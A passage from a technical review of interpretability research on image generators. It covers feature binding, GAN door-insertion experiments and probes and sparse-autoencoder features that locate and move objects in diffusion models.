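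Plain diffusion transformers can work without such long skips. In *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026), adding them to a plain transformer hardly changed its FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better (from 3.59 to 3.63). Adding them to a U-shaped transformer that compresses its middle layers improved FID from 3.50 to 3.10. Bau and colleagues' argument holds better for the plain design, if the researcher takes all the values that pass from one block to the next, including those for text tokens. It still doesn't hold for the MLP neurons inside a block, because their output is added to a stream of values that bypasses them, so information can reach the image without passing through them.

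The many denoising steps weaken the argument further. Each step uses the prompt again, and some samplers also add fresh noise along the way, so the activations in one layer at one step don't have to determine the final arrangement. If a probe can't find the cat's final position at step five of 50, the position may still be undecided. If it can, we learn something about when and where the position is settled. We can't learn this from probing a GAN layer, because success there is guaranteed.

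### Why a sum loses the order

A simple way to represent several concepts at once is to give each one a vector and add the vectors. Take two axes and let

$$\text{left} = (1,0), \quad \text{right} = (0,1), \quad \text{cat} = (1,0), \quad \text{dog} = (0,1)$$

For a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the sum is

$$\text{left} + \text{cat} + \text{right} + \text{dog} = (2,2)$$

For a dog on the left and a cat on the right, the same four vectors add up to (2,2) again. Using longer vectors or separate axes for animals and places wouldn't help, because vectors have the same sum in any order.

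Role-filler binding solves the problem by multiplying before it adds. "Left" and "right" are roles, and the cat and the dog are the fillers that take them. The tensor product, a construction that Smolensky introduced in 1990, writes the role as a column and the filler as a row and multiplies the two into a matrix. Adding the matrices for a cat on the left and a dog on the right gives a diagonal matrix:

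$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A dog on the left and a cat on the right give the anti-diagonal matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

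Addition preserves which animal is where because "cat on the left" and "cat on the right" are already different matrices. Multiplying the row vector (1,0) by the matrix gives the animal on the left. The result is (1,0), the cat, for the diagonal matrix and (0,1), the dog, for the anti-diagonal matrix.

In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) study how the human brain distinguishes "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". They say that for a binding, the pattern for a cat in one role must differ from the patterns for a cat in another role and a dog in the same role. They call sums of parts that ignore structure "clear non-starters".

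The roles don't need axes of their own. If left is (1,1) and right is (1,−1), the two scenes become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is the same in both and indicates only that a cat and a dog are present. Only the signs of the bottom row encode the order. A researcher who recorded just the two units in the top row would find that they correctly detect the cat and the dog, but could not tell from them which animal is on the left.

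Lalisse and Smolensky looked for overlapping roles of this kind in brain scans of 25 people who read such sentences. An earlier analysis had found two separate regions, one with information about who chases and one with information about who is chased. Their own analysis indicates that the patterns for the two roles overlap in space. The effects were small, around one or two percentage points, and the analysis was exploratory, but the overlap is a reason not to look only for units dedicated to one role.

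### A feature map already has this form

The values of a convolutional layer form a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. If $e_p$ is a vector with a 1 for position $p$ and zeros elsewhere, and $r_p$ holds all the channel values at that position, the whole layer is

$$r = \sum_p e_p\, r_p^{\top}$$

This is a tensor product with positions as roles and channel values as fillers. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out that when roles are this simple, the tensor product reduces to a set of slots, separate stores that keep objects apart. The paper calls the positions of a convolutional network "spatial slots" and notes their limits: an object changes slots when it moves, and the scheme suits objects that are well separated and about the right size. The grid in layer four of the church generator is coarse, so two small objects can share a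 slot.

For a grid with only two positions, one cat unit and one dog unit, the diagonal and anti-diagonal matrices are the activations for the two scenes. The cat unit's feature map is its column, which is (1,0) when the cat is on the left and (0,1) when it is on the right. The whole map therefore encodes where the cat is, and the cat and dog maps together encode which animal is on the left. The cat map's value at a single position encodes only whether a cat is there. A summary over positions, such as each map's maximum, discards the roles, because the maximum is 1 in both scenes. Bau and colleagues' window test with unit 314 used a summary of this kind.

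The whole feature maps of concept-selective units encode a picture's layout. This follows almost automatically from how the units are defined, because a unit whose active region matches cats must indicate where the cats are. But this doesn't establish whether later layers compare a cat's position with a dog's, or whether the units encode instructions or rules.

Some kinds of composition are easier to read from feature maps than others. For one cat and one dog, a linear probe can subtract the cat's column number from the dog's, and the result is positive exactly when the cat is on the left. Colour binding is harder. Suppose a picture has two positions, and there are units for red, blue, square and circle, each responding only to its own feature. A red square and a blue circle can be placed in two ways, and across those two pictures each unit is active once at each position. The same is true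 of a blue square and a red circle. A linear probe's scores must therefore add up to the same total for each pair of pictures, so if both red-square pictures score above its threshold, at least one blue-square picture does too.

A probe that multiplies the red and square values at each position and adds the products avoids this difficulty, giving 1 for a red square and 0 for a blue one. The feature maps contain the information, but extracting it requires multiplication. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of gap between linear and quadratic probes, although in a summary vector and not in a generator's feature maps.

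### Is a list of features enough?

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods aim at a catalogue of interpretable feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that such a catalogue is incomplete without an account of relational composition, by which they mean how a network combines feature vectors to represent relationships. Most computer programs use data structures far more intricate than sets, they point out, and networks may do so too. They survey several mechanisms for combining a vector $x$ with a vector $y$:

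| Mechanism | How it relates $x$ to $y$ | What a search for features might find |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | $Ax + By$, with two fixed matrices | Several vectors for one concept |
| Pointer | $x + Ap$, where $p$ is the position of $y$ | Positions instead of concepts |
| Shared identifier | $A_{\mathrm{id}}x \approx A_{\mathrm{id}}y$ | Possibly nothing |
| Projected tensor product | $\pi(xy^{\top})$, where $\pi$ shortens the result | A vector for every pair of concepts |

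Matrix binding is plausible for transformers because an attention head does something like it when it adds transformed information from one position to another. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. They cite studies of language models for pointers and identifiers. An identifier works like a matching tag on two tokens, and the tags could be effectively random from one prompt to the next, as long as different pairs have different tags. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence for tensor products in trained networks, including largely negative results for CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts to vectors.

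Matrix binding can produce "echo features", which are distinct vectors for the same concept. With $m$ concepts and representations of the form $x + Ay$, an autoencoder would probably find $2m$ vectors, the original vector for each concept and a copy transformed by $A$. Separate vectors for "cat, sitting" and "cat, sat upon" would be valuable for studying composition because they distinguish the cat's roles, though someone cataloguing concepts would see them as needless duplicates.

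Echoes can in turn cause a "predict/control discrepancy", where the vector that best predicts the network's behaviour isn't the one that best changes it. In an image generator, a probe might read "red" from a copy that attention had brought over from a neighbouring object, and removing that copy could leave the colours unchanged. The remaining error is "dark matter", information that the search misses altogether. Shared identifiers are an example, because a network that relied on them could bind every colour correctly without any unit that looks relevant. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and often based on idealised settings, so these errors are worth checking for, but nobody has shown that they are common in image generators.

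### Features for whole combinations

A defender of catalogues can reply that a plain sum of features needs no further account if the set is rich enough to include one feature for "red square" and another for "cat left of dog". This is plausible. Bricken and colleagues found one feature in a language model for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) that CLIP's vector for a picture of two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. On one set of rendered scenes, such sums accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation, depending on how they estimated the object vectors.

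Counting the combinations shows how far this can go. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues used in 2018 distinguishes 336 classes of object and 25 materials:

| What needs a feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Each object class | 336 |
| Each object class in each material | 336 × 25 = 8,400 |
| Each ordered pair of classes, for "left of" | 336 × 335 = 112,560 |
| Each ordered triple of classes in a row | 336 × 335 × 334 ≈ 37.6 million |

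A layer of their generator has 512 units. Encoding a single relation between every ordered pair of just 253 concepts would use nearly all 64,000 features of Shabalin and colleagues' autoencoder. With positions as roles, by contrast, one unit per class is enough to show where everything is. Features for an object with its colour or material are therefore realistic, but features for every relation between two objects are much less so. Features for whole scenes are not feasible, since even Huang and colleagues' coloured shapes allow about a trillion different sets of objects.

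The defender can fairly object that most of these combinations never occur. A church generator doesn't need to represent "sofa left of bathtub", and superposition allows a layer to represent more features than its 512 units. The count therefore doesn't refute the view for common combinations, and the view has to be tested on rare ones. Wattenberg and Viégas add that an autoencoder may get too few examples of a rare combination to find its feature, even if the network has one.

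As *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* observes, features specific to each object also make the objects hard to compare, because the features lack a common format. If "red square" and "red circle" are two separate features, nothing in them indicates that both objects are red, and what the network has learned about red squares doesn't carry over to red circles.

Experiments on how features combine also need to include relations between concepts, not just their presence together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes a preliminary study of whether an autoencoder's features combine predictably in a toy model with 10, 50 or 100 true features, each of which switches on independently with a probability of 0.2. The toy model has no relations between its features, so even if the autoencoder's features combined perfectly predictably, the study would not show whether they encode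 binding or spatial relations.

Uselis and colleagues' results suggest that networks can learn either kind of solution. They found that CLIP turns concepts into object vectors differently for different combinations, which amounts to memorising the objects and keeps it from generalising to new ones. Small transformers they trained from scratch on enough combinations instead learned to multiply concepts together, and these models also handled combinations missing from their training data. Neither CLIP nor the small transformers generate images, so image generators need their own tests. Held-out combinations suit this purpose because a generator that correctly draws a pairing it never saw in training can't be relying on a feature for that pairing.

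## Whether an object fits its surroundings

The experiments with GAN units test contextual fit more directly than they test other kinds of composition, because researchers can force the same door units on in different surroundings and compare the results.

### Forcing a door at every position

In a fuller version of the experiment from 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in layer four of the church generator by how well they matched doors and took the top 20. They forced these units on at one position of the 8-by-8 grid, let the later layers finish the picture, and used a segmentation network to count the new door pixels. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 generated pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions. They set each unit to the level it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions, so every insertion used the same 20 values.

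New doors appeared readily in buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. Bau and colleagues illustrate four attempts to insert a door, two in each of two pictures. Three produced different doors, each with a size, style and placement that suited the building. The fourth, on a tree, produced no door.

In the 2018 version, Bau and colleagues instead chose the 20 units by searching for the largest causal effect on doors, and set each one to its average activity at places where the generator draws doors. Insertions worked where the picture showed windows or bricks but failed on trees and in the sky. At most positions, no door appeared. Where there was already a door, the insertion could make it larger.

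The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of units or forced value. However, the same group ran both versions on the same kind of GAN, trained on the same collection of church photographs, so this isn't an independent replication.

### Following the signal through the later layers

Bau and colleagues also traced what happens to an inserted door after layer four. They forced the door units on at a sample of positions and measured how much each later layer changed. Because some units normally take much larger values than others, they divided each unit's change by its usual magnitude before averaging. Roughly, for layer $\ell$ with $N_\ell$ units,

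$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{u}\frac{\mathrm{mean}\,|r'_{\ell,u} - r_{\ell,u}|}{\mathrm{mean}\,|r_{\ell,u}|}$$

where $r_{\ell,u}$ is the feature map of unit $u$ without the insertion and $r'_{\ell,u}$ is the same map with it.

The change grew with each layer and peaked at layer twelve. In layer fourteen, the last before the network computes colours, it was larger for doors inserted near buildings than for doors inserted near trees and sky. Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can suppress a door that does not fit its surroundings.

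The trace measures the size of the change, not its content. Some of the large change near buildings must be the door itself, since a finished door adds edges, panels and a frame. The small change in the sky is ambiguous. Something may cancel the door signal there, or the signal may stay small because there is no wall to amplify it.

A toy model shows the difference. Let $d$, $w$ and $s$ be 1 where door, wall and sky units are active and 0 elsewhere, and suppose that a unit in a later layer draws a door whenever its value is above zero:

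| Place of the insertion ($d = 1$) | Needs support: $\max(0,\, d + w - 1)$ | Veto: $\max(0,\, d - s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wall ($w = 1$, $s = 0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Sky ($w = 0$, $s = 1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Neither ($w = 0$, $s = 0$) | 0 | 1 |

Under both versions, doors appear in walls but not in the sky, so the two differ only at positions with neither wall nor sky. Doors fail to appear at most positions, which fits the need for support somewhat better, because otherwise trees and grass would have to suppress doors as well as sky. A direct test would be to switch off the sky units at a position in the sky while forcing the door units on. A door should then appear if sky units suppress doors, but not if doors need a wall.

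Bau and colleagues already assumed suppression when they asked in 2018, "How does the GAN suppress the signal in the later layers?" That question and their question about the sky were still open in their later talk abstract, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

### What follows for the door units

The inference from these results to the encoding of fit has three steps:

1. The door units at the chosen position have the same values in every insertion.
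2. Whether a door appears depends on the position.
3. So the values of the door units do not settle whether a door appears. That depends on the other units in layer four and on how later layers combine them with the door units.

The finished picture is $f(k, r_{\text{rest}})$, where $k$ is the set of forced values and $r_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else in the layer. If the picture changes while $k$ stays the same, the cause must be in $r_{\text{rest}}$.

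Height in the image, rather than the surroundings, might determine where the church generator draws doors. Sky is at the top of a church photograph and doors are near the bottom, so later layers could suppress doors high in the image. Generators can have the position information this requires. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to recover a position's grid coordinates in the diffusion model SDXL Turbo with about 96% to 99% accuracy, although the model receives no explicit code for position. But height can't be the whole explanation in the church generator, because it also fails to draw doors in trees, which stand on the ground beside the doors.

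The three steps validly show that these 20 units, at these values, do not contain the whole rule. Door units might still carry some information about fit, and three features of the experiment limit how well it can test this.

In the 2018 version, each forced unit received a value typical for it where there are doors, while the other 492 units at that position kept their own values. In the sky, this gave layer five signals for a door and for sky at the same position, a combination that would hardly ever have occurred in training. The layer's response may reflect how the network handles conflicting signals more than what it has learned about doors and their surroundings. In a wall, the mixture is much closer to what the generator produces by itself.

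**The 20 door units may be only part of how the generator represents a door.** Ablating 20 tree units left almost half of the tree pixels in place, and doors may also be spread over more than 20 units. Both ways of choosing the door units favoured those that matter in buildings. The 2020 ranking compared units with doors the generator had drawn, which are nearly all in buildings. The 2018 search used only positions that either had a door or would get one if all 512 units took their typical door values. It left out positions where even that would fail, so it never tested for units that could add a door there.

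Bau and colleagues say that setting all the units at a position to their door values tends strongly to produce a door, but they give no separate result for the sky. If a door appeared there, the obstacle in the original experiment was the 492 untouched units at the same position, but if none appeared, the neighbouring positions must matter.

The generator rarely activates its door units in the sky by itself, since otherwise those units would not match doors so well. The layers before layer four have therefore largely applied the rule that doors belong on walls by the time the door units take their values. Later layers also suppress misplaced doors, but ordinary pictures seldom need this. Inserting a door by activating the units directly bypasses the earlier layers. In an untouched picture, an active door unit is probably good evidence of a wall nearby, so a probe could recover something about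 the wall from the door units.

A unit's activity in one part of an image can depend on what appears in a distant part. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a learned feature for despair in a vision transformer that recognises pictures. The feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together, even though its activity peaks far from the pills. Such features were rare in the early layers and made up about 14% of the features the researchers inspected in layer 22. Nobody seems to have checked whether the door units depend on walls in this way. One could test this by changing the walls in layer three and recording the door units' activity in layer four.

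Even if they do, that would count as encoding only in the weaker senses. Encoding in the strongest sense would require later layers to use the activity of door units as a sign of wall. Forcing those units on in the sky might then produce some wall along with the door. The published counts cover only door pixels, so they would not show a patch of wall without a door.

### Walls behind the trees

Removing an object also tests fit, because the generator has to fill the gap. When ablation removed trees, walls and windows appeared in their place, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Either the generator had already computed the walls and windows, as Bau and colleagues believe, or later layers filled the gap based on its surroundings.

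If they are right, layer four represents both a tree and a wall at the same position, one in front of the other. This would be a stronger finding than showing that the layer represents the layout of visible objects, which it has to do anyway. Recordings made before the ablation could help test this. If wall and window units are more active where a tree stands in front of a church than where one stands in front of open sky, the layer probably already represented the hidden wall before the ablation.

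Under both explanations, the 20 tree units do not determine what replaces the tree. The other units and the later layers produce something that fits the surroundings, just as they adapt a forced door to its building.

The hidden walls also complicate the door results. Some trees stand in front of a church, and forcing the door units on there might add a door to the wall behind the tree, where it can't be seen. A count of visible door pixels would record this as a failure. Forcing the door units on and the tree units off at the same position would show whether the model adds hidden doors.

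### A rule, or only what occurs together

Church photographs have no doors in the sky, so a generator that had learned only which things occur together would also fail to draw them there. But a window is the best place to insert a door, even though the two can't occupy the same spot in a photograph, so the generator can't be relying only on which things occur together at one position in training photographs. It may have learned that both are openings in a wall, or the window may just supply a frame that later layers can turn into a door.

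Co-occurrence can also go a long way towards what looks like a rule. Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros (2025), in *Visual Jenga*, start from the fact that pictures of cups usually show a table while pictures of tables seldom show a cup:

$$P(\text{table} \mid \text{cup}) \gg P(\text{cup} \mid \text{table})$$

They take this asymmetry to mean that the cup depends on the table. To measure dependence between two objects in a picture, they erase one object, have a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fill the hole several times, and score how much the fillings differ from the original object, then repeat the process for the other object. Many things can replace a cat on a table, but the model nearly always replaces the table with another table-like support. The object with the more varied replacements is the dependent one, which could be removed first without upsetting the scene.

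This gave the right order for 610 of 668 pairs of objects in indoor photographs, or 91.32%. A rule of always removing the smaller object first did almost as well, at 90.12%. On 40 harder pairs, the size rule did no better than chance, while the diffusion model got 65% or 70% right (the paper gives both figures). For whole scenes, human judges accepted the model's removal sequence in 40 of 56 cases (71%), compared with about 43% for the size rule.

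A diffusion model's knowledge of which objects occur together thus seems to be enough, at least much of the time, to tell which object supports which. The study examines the model's behaviour, not its individual units. It still weakens the inference from "the generator keeps doors in walls" to "the generator has a rule about doors", because both may describe the same learned statistics. Any real difference between them would appear in unfamiliar cases, such as a door in a cliff or a hedge.

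### Changing a rule in the weights

No later study seems to have directly explained why inserting a door into the sky fails. The closest work searches the generator's weights for rules of this kind. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents that work as a follow-up to the failed door insertions.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat a convolutional layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key $k$ is the list of values of all units at one position, and tends to be similar at similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers. The value $v$ is the small pattern of activity that the layer produces in response, with $v \approx Wk$ for the layer's weights $W$. To make the layer respond to a chosen key $k_*$ with something new, they change the weights to

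$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^{\top}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*$$

where $C$ summarises which keys are common, and the vector $\Lambda$ sets the new response. For any key $k$ the output changes by $\Lambda\,(d^{\top}k)$. Keys that resemble $k_*$ in its distinctive respects get the new response, and keys for which $d^{\top}k$ is zero keep the old one.

One of Bau and colleagues' edits changes a relation between separate objects. In a kitchen GAN, adding windows to a wall also brightens the reflections on shiny tabletops. They took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and searched for a change to one layer that would swap the bright and dim reflections. In their example pictures, adding windows in the edited generator dims the tabletops. The generator still draws both windows and tables, so an edit can change the relation without removing either object. This doesn't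 prove that the original rule sits in the edited layer, because the effect might be reversible at any layer between the windows and the finished tabletop.

Other edits put objects where they don't belong. The researchers copied a rider's helmet onto a horse's head in one picture and marked a few more horse heads, after which the generator put hats on horses generally. In a church generator, they replaced domes with spires or with trees. Across 10,000 pictures, 92.03% of dome pixels changed to spire in the first edit, but only 48.65% changed to tree in the second. The generator may be less able to produce trees on towers, or the segmentation network may have trouble recognising them there.

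So many trees may appear because these edits set all the units in a patch, whereas the door experiment set 20 and left 492 unchanged. With all the units set, later layers will produce a tree growing out of a church, which they can't have learned from photographs. This suggests that doors failed to appear in the sky partly because of the 492 unchanged units. The comparison is loose, though, because the church generator here is a StyleGAN2, whereas the door experiment used an older GAN.

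### In diffusion models

No published study appears to have repeated the door experiment in a diffusion model, inserting an object at every position and counting the results for each kind of background. Two studies did something similar, but both used learned features instead of neurons.

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo and built a tool for adding a feature to any region of a picture during generation. One block has features for small details, such as the buttons on a suit, collars, or the lower jaws of animals. Adding these features works well "as long as the context is relevant", and the researchers think they often affect the picture only in combination with features in earlier and later blocks. When they turned on a detail feature everywhere with an empty prompt, they got an abstract-looking image that was hard to relate to the detail. Features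 from another block change the texture of a hand-drawn region, and the rest of the picture stays largely the same.

The detail features thus resemble the door units, and their dependence on other features is closer to a lack of support than to active suppression. But this is only an impression from looking at examples, since Surkov and colleagues didn't compare, say, a collar feature on a neck with the same feature in the sky.

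In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tried to control the layout of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by amplifying an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressing them elsewhere. They did not set out to compare suitable with unsuitable surroundings. The intervention moved objects in the early denoising steps but no longer worked by the middle ones. This matters to anyone repeating the door experiment, because a door that fails to appear in the sky at a late step might also have failed to appear in a wall.

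## Where objects are placed in the picture

Researchers study when a diffusion model sets the positions of objects by reading those positions from its activations while the picture is still mostly noise, or by changing the activations and checking whether the objects move. Most of this work is on learned features rather than neurons, and uses Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net.

### Reading a layout during the first step

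Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as it generated pictures from 200,000 captions. They chose three cross-attention blocks in the U-Net, one in the middle with a grid of 8 by 8 positions and the nearest one on either side, each with a grid of 16 by 16. At each position they recorded the block's update, which is its output minus its input. They did this at the beginning, middle and end of each 50-step run. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each combination of block and step, with 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 could be active at one position.

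To name the features, they generated pictures from another 40,000 captions and used a chain of vision models to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active region overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. This resembles network dissection, except that the feature may come from the first step, long before the object is visible. One feature can have several names, such as "lawn", "golf course" and "football field".

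The predicted layout comes from using these names in reverse:

1. At each position, take the most active features and look up their names.
2. Turn the names into an average word vector, using a method (Word2Vec) that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts.
3. Compare that vector with the vector for a noun in the prompt, such as "church", and mark the positions where the two are similar enough.

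The marked positions form a predicted outline, which Tinaz and colleagues compared with the object's outline in the finished picture. On 5,000 new captions, predictions from the middle block at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26. The network computes these activations before it produces its first estimate of the picture, and that estimate shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the run. In one late prediction, the outline of a church left out its doors and windows, probably because more specific features had become active there.

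An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. If the predicted and actual regions were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap. Marking the entire picture would also score 0.26 for an object that fills 26% of it, and Tinaz and colleagues don't report the score for this guess. The predicted regions in their examples lie roughly where the objects end up, which is better evidence than the average IoU.

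Another of their results suggests that part of the score has little to do with the prompt. Guidance compares a run with the prompt to a run without it, and features from both predicted the layout at the first step, although those from the run with the prompt did better. At that point, the run without the prompt has received only noise, so its features can't contain information about which objects the prompt names. Predictions from them must rely on where objects usually are in pictures, or on patterns in the noise that favour an object in one place over another.

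The noise can plausibly have this influence because Tinaz and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that normally adds no fresh noise during generation. The starting noise and the prompt therefore already determine the layout, much as the random vector does in a GAN. The new finding is that part of the layout can be read from named features at single positions, without training a model to predict layouts.

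### Moving an object by moving its features

Reading the layout doesn't show that the model uses these features to place objects. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by changing the middle block's update $\Delta_{ij}$ at position $(i,j)$ to

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{inside the quarter} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

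where the vectors $\mathbf{f}_c$ are the features named after the object and $\beta_{ij}$ sets the strength. An intervention succeeded if the object's centre of mass in the finished picture lay in the chosen quarter. They tried this with ten kinds of object, including bees, phones and doors, and all four quarters.

In a second experiment, they added a feature for an overall style, such as "cartoon", at every position. They counted the result as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the words for that style rose at all.

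| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Closer to the intended look | Visible change from the intended look (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so higher values mean larger changes. In the early stage, adding the "cartoon" feature everywhere mostly rearranged the picture and didn't make it look like a cartoon. Because strongly altering other features at that stage can also rearrange the picture, a new arrangement is weak evidence that the altered feature represents position. The quarter experiment is more convincing because the object usually appeared where the researchers had chosen.

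The stages in the table are not directly comparable because Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Placement may have failed in the middle stage partly because the strength was lower. They think the early stage needs a large value because information also reaches the picture through skip connections and through the run without the prompt. But a strength of 400 already distorted pictures in the middle stage, so a higher one might only have distorted them more without fixing placement.

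In the middle stage, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, where there was a teacup. The teacup turned into a book, and the large book stayed where it was. At this stage, the book features could evidently still make the model draw a book where they were active, but could no longer move the book it had already begun to draw.

### Objects, background and depth

An earlier study of the same model used probes instead of learned features. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained some linear probes to separate the most eye-catching object from its background and others to estimate how far away each part of the scene is. The model itself had been trained without depth information. They trained a separate probe for each self-attention layer at each of the 15 denoising steps, and applied it to the layer's output one position at a time.

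Other networks produced the labels by outlining the main object and estimating depth in the finished pictures. After removing corrupted or otherwise unsuitable images, Chen and colleagues had 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing. They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient (twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas) and the depth probe with root-mean-square error.

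| Activations that the probe read | Object against background (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion network with random weights, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Compressor, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Compressor, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A Dice coefficient of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.74, much higher than the 0.26 that Tinaz and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues trained their probe on outlines to locate only the main object, of any kind, whereas Tinaz and colleagues had to locate the object for each noun without such training.

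The random network shows that the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. By the last steps, a diffusion network receives a nearly finished picture, so it might just be recognising an object that is already there. At step five, however, a probe on the compressor, which turns latents into pixels, could hardly find the object in the same latents, while a probe on the diffusion network found it almost as well as at the end. The diffusion network therefore makes the object's location much easier to read than it is in the latents.

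Convolutional layers gave weaker results than self-attention layers. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 positions, so one filter covered much of the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that estimating depth requires information from the whole scene, which self-attention can collect at any resolution.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probes read. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide, then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar intervention on depth in the first three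 steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Changing the information the probes read therefore changed the picture as intended, though not perfectly.

As in the quarter experiment, timing mattered. Interventions late in the run could not effectively move the object. Results from two different methods therefore indicate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixes the positions of its main objects early.

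The object probe also suggests that a catalogue of neurons selective for concepts such as cats, cars and chairs could miss some information about layout. The test pictures contained people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machines, and the probe for a given layer and step used the same direction for all of them. Some information about where an object is can therefore be read without identifying the object.

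Depth comes closer to a relation between objects, because comparing the depth values at two positions shows which object is nearer to the viewer. In a few hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues added a more distant copy of an object to the depth map. The model drew a second object, which became blurrier or smaller when they moved the copy further back. They had also shrunk the distant copy in the map, so the second object's smaller size does not show that the model applied perspective by itself. The examples show that the model can follow a depth order imposed by the researchers, but not how it would choose one from a prompt such as "a dog behind a chair".

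### Which blocks arrange the picture

SDXL Turbo can draw a picture in a single step, so Surkov and colleagues compared its blocks rather than early and late steps. Using five prompts, they switched off each of the 11 blocks with cross-attention, then trained autoencoders on the four with the greatest influence. They also strengthened or weakened individual features and measured how much the colours changed where the feature was active and where it was not.

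| Block | Effect of switching it off | Change where the feature is active | Change where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Different object sizes, orientations and framing | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | Fewer local details, with the composition mostly intact | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | Loss of most colours and textures | 125.0 | 26.8 |

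The changes are measured on a scale from 0 to 765, under the strongest negative intervention. The paper's table labels the two columns the other way round, but according to the paper's text, effects are stronger inside the active region.

The first block, down.2.1, affects arrangement more than the others do, and users of the model already called it the "composition" block. The evidence from switching it off is only a visual comparison of a few pictures, but measurements of individual features are consistent with it. A feature in this block changes the rest of the picture almost as much as the region where it is active, whereas a feature in up.0.1 changes its own region more than four times as much as the rest. Where a feature in down.2.1 is active is therefore a poor guide to where it changes the picture.

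Results for the middle block are less consistent across models. Tinaz and colleagues moved objects by changing this block in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Surkov and colleagues found that changing it in SDXL Turbo had little effect. Tinaz and colleagues could also read the layout from all three blocks they studied, and none was strongly specialised. Many blocks may contain layout information, even if only some can readily be used to change the layout.

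Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test which features are useful for which kinds of edit. Each example has two prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". The model generates both images from the same noise. The researchers then take the features that distinguish the pig and transfer them to the run that generates the bunny. They measure how far the result moves towards the pig prompt and how much the rest of the picture changes.

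RIEBench has 296 examples in nine categories:

| Kind of edit | Number of examples | Block with the most selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object | 36 | up.0.0 |
| Add an object | 27 | up.0.0 |
| Delete an object | 43 | up.0.0 |
| Change the content | 21 | up.0.0 |
| Change a pose | 20 | up.0.0 |
| Change a colour | 30 | up.0.1 |
| Change a material | 26 | up.0.1 |
| Change the background | 46 | up.0.1 |
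| Change the style | 47 | up.0.1 |

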